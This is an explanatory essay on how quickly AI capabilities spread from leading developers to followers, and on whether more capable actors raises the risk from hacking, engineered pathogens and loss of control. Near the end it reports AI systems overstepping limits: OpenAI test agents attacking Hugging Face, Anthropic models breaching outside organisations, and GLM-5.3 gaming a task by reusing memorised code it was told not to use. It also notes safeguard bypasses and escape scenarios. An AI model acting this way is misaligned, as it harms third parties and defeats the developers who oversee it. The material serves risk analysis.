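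The remaining disagreement matters for alignment because a leader that expects 3-fold progress and gets 60-fold would have less than a third of the time it planned for. In the worked example of waiting and acting, safety work lowers the risk of a failed attempt from 50 to 10 percent in 3.2 years, but only to 21 percent in 1.7 years and to 30 percent in one year.

The later dates are less reliable. A fall to $1 million requires the same rate to continue through a 10,000-fold drop in cost, and large-scale methods may stop helping well before then. The calculation also covers only the final training run. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and an outsider who can't get similar data may have to use much more compute.

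Lack of skill can delay a follower as much as lack of money. Mertens and colleagues found that small developers were about 60 times less efficient than Microsoft. A small group that far behind the best developer would reach any given cost 1.6 years later than the table shows if progress is 10-fold a year, and 2.9 years later if it is 3-fold.

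## How long followers take to catch up

Falling costs determine when a follower could afford a capability. A follower also needs chips, data and skilled staff, though it can sometimes download somebody else's model instead. Researchers measure the lag by comparing the release dates of models that do equally well on the same tests. By most measurements, the best open models are three to seven months behind the best closed ones, but test results can understate the gap.

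### Who the followers are

About five companies, all American, can train a model that is close to the best in the world. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data for late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of it. xAI also has the computing power, since Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times as much as GPT-4.

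Other companies can match what the leaders did some months earlier. They include the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Amazon joined them in December 2026 with Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) describes as the strongest American open model. Counting models makes this group look bigger than it is, because one developer often releases several. Epoch AI had found more than 30 models on the scale of GPT-4 by June 2025, but at least ten developers have beaten the original GPT-4 on tests: the five leaders, the four Chinese companies and Amazon.

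Everyone else can only run or adapt a model that someone has published. Nobody knows how many people and organisations could do this, but a medium-sized company could afford the hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open model at its release in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the weights fit on two dozen H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them costs about $50 an hour.

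Weaker models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less. The list also shows what someone can do just by running a model, with an example in which Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

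### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it takes the open model with the highest score so far and counts back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts the two models as level if the open one comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

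Raschka uses a simpler rule, applied to an index from the company Artificial Analysis. He counts the days from the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open model to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

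*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only the ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

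Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index for the same kind of ability. The table lists these results alongside Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models.

| Measurement | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open model | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model | General | 4 months on average |
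| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese model | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Leading open models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

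Hacking is the only dangerous capability in the table, and a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The leaders had made a big jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat that jump.

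GLM-5.3 did so, at least in part. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the model had strong abilities of the same kind about five months after Anthropic's announcement. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's figure is only slightly longer.

In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with the release ten weeks later of Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01, points out that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed tested hacking. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3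 on offensive hacking, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. Amodei's estimate therefore held up better than the general benchmarks suggested.

### What the tests can miss

The measured lag depends heavily on which tests are used. On one index from Artificial Analysis, scaling01 finds that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind. On another index from the same company, Raschka finds 95 days. On the ECI, scaling01 gets 4.4 to 5.3 months from preliminary results. The index with the shortest lag gives 58 percent of its weight to short programming problems and tasks for AI agents. The ECI instead estimates how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

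Test scores can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse when the questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. Good scores also don't guarantee that a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used DeepSeek's much-discussed R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

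Leaders also keep some models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The company released Fable 5, a public model with a similar score, three and a half months later. A comparison of public models leaves out that gap, so a follower that seemed three months behind Fable 5 would be more than six months behind Anthropic.

Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, and a faulty setup at an outside hosting company can lower a model's score. A developer also has its model before anyone else does. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights only at the end of the month, so its own lag was shorter than that of people who download its models.

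Most of these figures also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The deadline depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which may be longer if the leader has just made a big jump. Extending past trends, scaling01 estimates that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview's overall score almost nine months after its announcement. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in hacking much sooner, so a follower can gain a dangerous ability well before it catches up overall.

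### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a follower that caught up with little compute. It released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024, 21 months after the release of GPT-4. Epoch AI gives V3 a higher score than GPT-4 and estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. According to Josephson, V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had taken 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100.

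Much of the saving came from V3's design. It uses only part of its network for each piece of text, its attention mechanism needs less memory, and it does some calculations at lower precision. According to Josephson, the most valuable of these methods help mainly in large models.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, 130 days earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of ten times as much for o1. If these figures are right, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 took only about a fifth as much compute as V3 itself.

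Several AI companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. OpenAI had kept the details of its method private but had shown that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first one did.

A company with only a few million dollars couldn't have developed DeepSeek's V3. The final training run would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, but that figure leaves out staff and all the earlier experiments, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments.

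DeepSeek also struggled to stay close. Its V3.2 model, from December 2025, used barely more training compute than R1 and scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 from April. By Raschka's method, it was at least 7.5 months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, may have used 16 times as much compute.

### How followers make up for having less compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could catch up only through better shared methods and cheaper chips, its lag would depend on how fast both improved. With methods improving 10-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold, it would be more than ten months behind. With methods improving 3-fold, it would be 19 months behind. The measured lags are shorter, so either the tests overstate the followers' abilities or the followers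 have other ways to catch up.

Followers could invent better methods than the leaders. A shortage of compute encourages developers to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while a leader may not want to use an untested method in an enormous training run. But leaders can run more experiments and offer higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to find new methods first.

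Followers can also copy methods from published research or hire people who know them. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. However, even a follower that understands a new method immediately may need three months for a training run, while the leader keeps improving. Ideas and staff also move in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but others leave poorer organisations for the leaders, who also read what the followers publish.

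Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, probably helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

A model trained to copy another is usually worse if it is much smaller. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion.

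Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not 10-fold. If the cut were four-fold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a 2.5-fold gap to close. Closing it would take about four months if catch-up progress is 10-fold a year, and about eight months if it is 3-fold. Those times are close to the measured lags, although estimates of catch-up progress may already include some gains from distillation.

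A leader can limit distillation by hiding its model's reasoning, blocking suspicious customers or keeping its best model private. None of these measures helps if someone steals the weights. Copying a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, and a thief could take a model months before its release. The thief could also generate outputs without restriction, including the hidden reasoning, and use them to train other models. A thief with few chips and no experienced researchers could run the stolen model but might not be able to build a better one. We can learn little about theft from the measured lags, because a thief has no reason to enter a stolen model in public tests.

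### Whether the lag will last

Rising costs keep the number of companies at the frontier small. Epoch AI expects the leading American companies to have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. Export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold back Chinese developers, so Epoch thinks their gap with the American companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap depends on export policy, smuggling, chip rentals and how much China invests. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

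Signs of this appeared in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and that Z.ai had reportedly delayed its releases. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation. The article estimates that the lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six. Past trends don't settle whether it will, because they also depend on the index used. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never catching up on the ECI.

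People who only run published models also depend on what developers decide to release. Meta once argued strongly for open models but released its 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed one, and Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed models too. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed to open models after R1. If every strong follower stopped publishing weights, those companies would be no further behind, but everyone else would have to wait much longer or steal a model.

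Automated research could change the lag more than any of this. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They estimate that better software currently halves the compute needed for the same performance about every six months, and that software improves faster than research effort grows. They conclude that progress could keep accelerating once AI improves AI, and might produce dramatically better systems within months on the same hardware. Limited compute for experiments and the length of training runs would slow this, though they think developers could partly get around both.

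A leader with ten times the compute could run more of these researchers than a follower, and its researchers would also be better. The same lag in months would then mean a much larger gap in ability. In early 2026, the best open models were on average eight ECI points behind, or about six months under Epoch AI's stricter rule, a pace of 16 points a year. If the pace tripled and followers stayed six months behind, the gap would be 24 points, the same as between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

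The followers might not keep up with the faster pace. Suppose the leader starts eight points ahead and speeds up to 48 points a year, while a follower continues at 16. After a year, the leader is 40 points ahead. The lag as usually measured is ten months, because the leader passed the follower's current level ten months ago. But at its own pace, the follower needs another two and a half years to reach the leader's current level. A government that watched only the usual lag figures would greatly underestimate the leader's advantage.

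As with faster investment, the leader gains this extra time only by arriving earlier, so careless followers arrive no later than they otherwise would. They arrive sooner if they copy the leader's new methods, distil its models or steal an automated researcher.

### Five other actors in two years

Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the first actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. No model can do that yet, but the spread of an ordinary level of ability gives a rough comparison. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, has an ECI score of 147.3. The table, compiled for this reference from Epoch AI's data, shows when other developers released a model with a higher score.

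| Developer | Model | Months after o3 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 11.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 11.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 11.7 |

Seven other developers passed o3 within a year. The exact dates mean little, because some models missed o3's score by less than the margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, fell short by 0.1 points in September 2025. Earlier models took longer to match. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Even so, "five in two years" looks cautious for the kind of ability these tests measure.

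Followers could still take longer to match a capability that could destroy the world. The first such system might need far more compute than most of them can afford, or automated research might have put the leader years ahead. In either case, only one or two other actors might have the capability two years later.

Published weights could instead make Yudkowsky's figure far too low. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights 9.4 months after o3 came out, which let anyone who could rent enough chips run a model better than o3. Until then, only a handful of companies could. Developers may be more careful about publishing a model they know is dangerous, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 even though it could build attacks on software.

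In the worked example of waiting and acting, the best chance of survival is 68 percent if a release raises the number of capable actors from three to a hundred after a year. It drops to 65 percent if the release comes after 9.4 months, and to 59 percent if it comes after five months, which was the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

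## Whether more capable actors means more danger

How soon other actors catch up matters for safety only if each new one makes a catastrophe more likely. The time-limit claim rests on the assumption that it does, because one careless actor can cause a catastrophe and nobody else can contain the damage. Whether this is true depends on the capability. The best evidence is on hacking and biology, and it supports different conclusions for each. Loss of control over an AI system differs from both, because the first actor to develop such a system may be as dangerous as the twentieth.

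### Absolute and relative danger

A capability is an absolute danger if a single use can cause a catastrophe no matter what AI everyone else has, and a relative danger if the harm depends on how the attacker's AI compares with the defenders'. An AI that can break into most of today's computers is a relative danger if defenders can use a better one to find and repair the same weaknesses first.

Whether the danger is relative or absolute determines how good defences have to be. Suppose capable actors make 100 attempts to cause harm, and defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, one attempt succeeds. If the danger is relative, the victims suffer a serious loss and everyone else improves their defences. If it is absolute, the world survives only if all 100 attempts fail, which has a 37 percent chance of happening. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of survival is practically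 zero. To raise it to 90 percent, defences would have to stop about 99.99 percent of those attempts.

Bostrom gives the best-known argument that absolute dangers may exist. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. A few people would want to destroy a city, and no police force could watch everyone.

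The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

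If one person in a million would use such a weapon, the risk depends mainly on how many people can get it. The chance that at least one person would use it is about 1 percent if 10,000 people have access, 63 percent if a million do, and nearly 100 percent if ten million do. Publishing the weights of a model with this kind of capability could end the window for solving alignment in a day.

Some of Bostrom's other examples don't need many actors. If a weapon lets whoever strikes first win safely, two rival states may be enough for a disaster, because each fears that the other will strike first. Limiting the technology to a few great powers wouldn't remove that danger.

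Bostrom treats the existence of a black ball as an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. His argument therefore supports taking absolute danger seriously, but it can't show that any particular AI capability is a black ball.

A danger is relative only if defenders get the capability before attackers do, and it helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers. Defenders must also be able to improve protection wherever it matters before the capability spreads, and society must be able to survive the attacks that still succeed.

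### Hacking: from a restricted model to an open one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company claimed that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

In the meantime, Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

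The partners found flaws much faster than before. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Repairs were slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and much of the internet relies on. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

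| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

If the unassessed findings are as reliable as the assessed ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 2 percent of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. These figures are from early in the programme, and Anthropic expected many more repairs soon. Companies that fix their own code can also work much faster. Business customers using a weaker, publicly available model repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

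Meanwhile, open models were catching up. In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model capable enough to justify withholding its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It also gave selected security partners early access, as Anthropic had, but for a much shorter time.

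GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on at least one demanding test. In 410 attempts each to build a complete attack on a part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Defenders therefore had a head start of less than five months, within the range AISI had measured for earlier open models.

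Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control those tools. The slow repairs in volunteer-run software give this argument some force. But a better tool for finding flaws doesn't help much if maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

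Repairs can even help attackers for a while, because the code of a fix may be public before users receive it, and it shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build attacks on Firefox that worked against six recent versions of the browser. Delivering updates faster would solve this problem, but giving defenders early access doesn't, because their own repairs reveal the flaws.

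By December, the leading models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, took over a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. They succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run of the better model cost $168. But the network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

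Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027. Its deputy technical chief considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already break into some British companies' networks without human help. Most of his advice doesn't require advanced AI. He tells organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates within hours, and keep tested backups.

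So far, hacking looks like a relative danger. Once users install a repair, that flaw is closed to every attacker, however many there are, and nothing in this record comes close to a catastrophe. But not everyone installs repairs in time. Suppose open models reach each new level of AI capability five months after the leaders do, and a hospital takes nine months to install the repairs that level makes necessary. The hospital is then exposed for four months each time. If the leaders reach a new level every four months, it is always exposed to attackers using open models.

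The deadline in this field therefore depends on whether followers catch up faster than defenders can make repairs, and each advance sets a new one. More attackers still do more damage because they can try more of the unprotected targets. The danger would become absolute only if attackers could use those targets to cause irreversible harm, for example by disabling essential services in many countries for a long time.

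### Biology: what novices managed in a laboratory

Defence is harder in biology than in software. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often help to write the fix, which the owner can then copy to millions of machines. Protecting people from a virus also takes physical work that a model can't do, such as installing air filters and giving vaccinations. Some precautions, such as monitoring waste water, would help against many diseases, but somebody has to set them up beforehand. If a pathogen spreads easily, a single release may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineered pathogens are therefore the most plausible absolute danger among the forms of misuse, so it is important to know how many people AI enables to make one.

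*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on this question so far. In the experiment, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

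The study randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
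| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. Many still struggled with practical work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use.

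A 1.4-fold increase in each person's chance of success adds fairly little danger compared with growth in the number of capable actors. If that number doubles every year, the increase adds as much danger as half a year of growth. A 2.6-fold increase, the top of the interval, adds as much as about 17 months of growth.

The trial can't rule out a large effect on the full sequence, because so few people completed it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

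The trial is even weaker evidence about later models, because participants used models from mid-2025 and the strongest systems have improved a great deal since. Future novices may also be better at getting useful answers from AI, and specialised tools or automated laboratories could take over some of the work that people found difficult. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

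Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent on biology problems that needed no laboratory. AI may therefore remove the shortage of knowledge first, leaving practical skill as the main limit on the number of capable people. This limit could last for years, or disappear quickly if machines learn to do the practical work.

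### Loss of control can start with the leader

With hacking and pathogens, a person chooses to do harm, whereas with loss of control the danger comes from the system, whose owner may have good intentions. Events in 2026 count against the idea that the first actor to build a dangerous system will be careful, which people often assume when they argue that followers set the deadline.

METR counted about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

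At the end of the month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. The earliest of these tests took place in April, the same month Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. A company can therefore fail to confine its own models even when it is cautious about releasing them to others.

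These incidents were not catastrophes, and the agents showed no sign of trying to gain lasting control of anything. Both companies published what had happened and paused some of their work, which a careless company catching up to them might not do. But the incidents involved two of the best-funded developers in the world. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents misbehaved at once, and all of them would be counted as one actor in a tally of capable companies.

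In the worked example of waiting and acting, every actor poses the same small risk each year. Suppose the leader also has a 10 percent chance of irreversibly losing control the first time it runs a dangerous system. Every survival figure in the example then falls by a tenth, and the best drops from 72 to 65 percent. Only alignment or reliable containment before that first run can prevent this drop, since changing the date of the decisive attempt or keeping followers out doesn't affect the leader's own risk.

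The leader may also remain the largest source of risk afterwards, because it has the most capable system and runs the most copies. If its yearly risk of losing control is 3 percent and each follower's is 0.1 percent, 30 followers together add about as much risk as the leader. If each follower is at least as dangerous as the leader, the number of followers matters much more.

Followers' systems have problems of their own. The security company Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, though in tests that did not forbid it. A developer can monitor a closed model and withdraw it if it behaves badly. If an open model has the same fault, thousands of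 people may run it, and nobody can switch off all the copies.

Experts also worry about what the leaders themselves do. Competition can make AI unsafe even if only two or three companies take part. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts rated dangerous capabilities in AI systems and competition between developers as the two most severe. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5 percent from dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent from competition if organisations and governments carried on as usual. These are subjective judgements, and a catastrophe in the survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less than human extinction.

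No one knows whether others could contain an escaped system. Hugging Face noticed the attack and recovered, so escaped agents with the capabilities of July 2026 were a relative danger. A system that could hide, copy itself widely and outthink the people looking for it might be an absolute danger.

### Where the number of actors sets the deadline

The number of actors matters most when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, defence is slow, and many people could act. Engineered pathogens are the clearest case. Alignment alone wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. Physical defences and limits on access have to be ready before practical skill stops being a barrier to making them.

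For hacking, the number of attackers matters less than how quickly defenders install patches. A single attacker may be enough to break into a system that nobody maintains, but even ten times as many attackers would achieve little if a system has no usable flaws. A longer delay before more actors gain a capability helps only if defenders use the time, and publishing a model can help defenders as well as attackers.

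For the risk of losing control, the first deadline for alignment is the day the leading developer runs a system it could not contain, even if it has no followers. If the leader aligns that system, the number of actors starts to matter, because each new developer that trains its own dangerous system may make a mistake the leader avoided. One such mistake is enough to lose control if nobody can contain the resulting system. Followers who run exact copies of a well-aligned model add less of this risk, as long as they don't retrain it in ways that undo the alignment.
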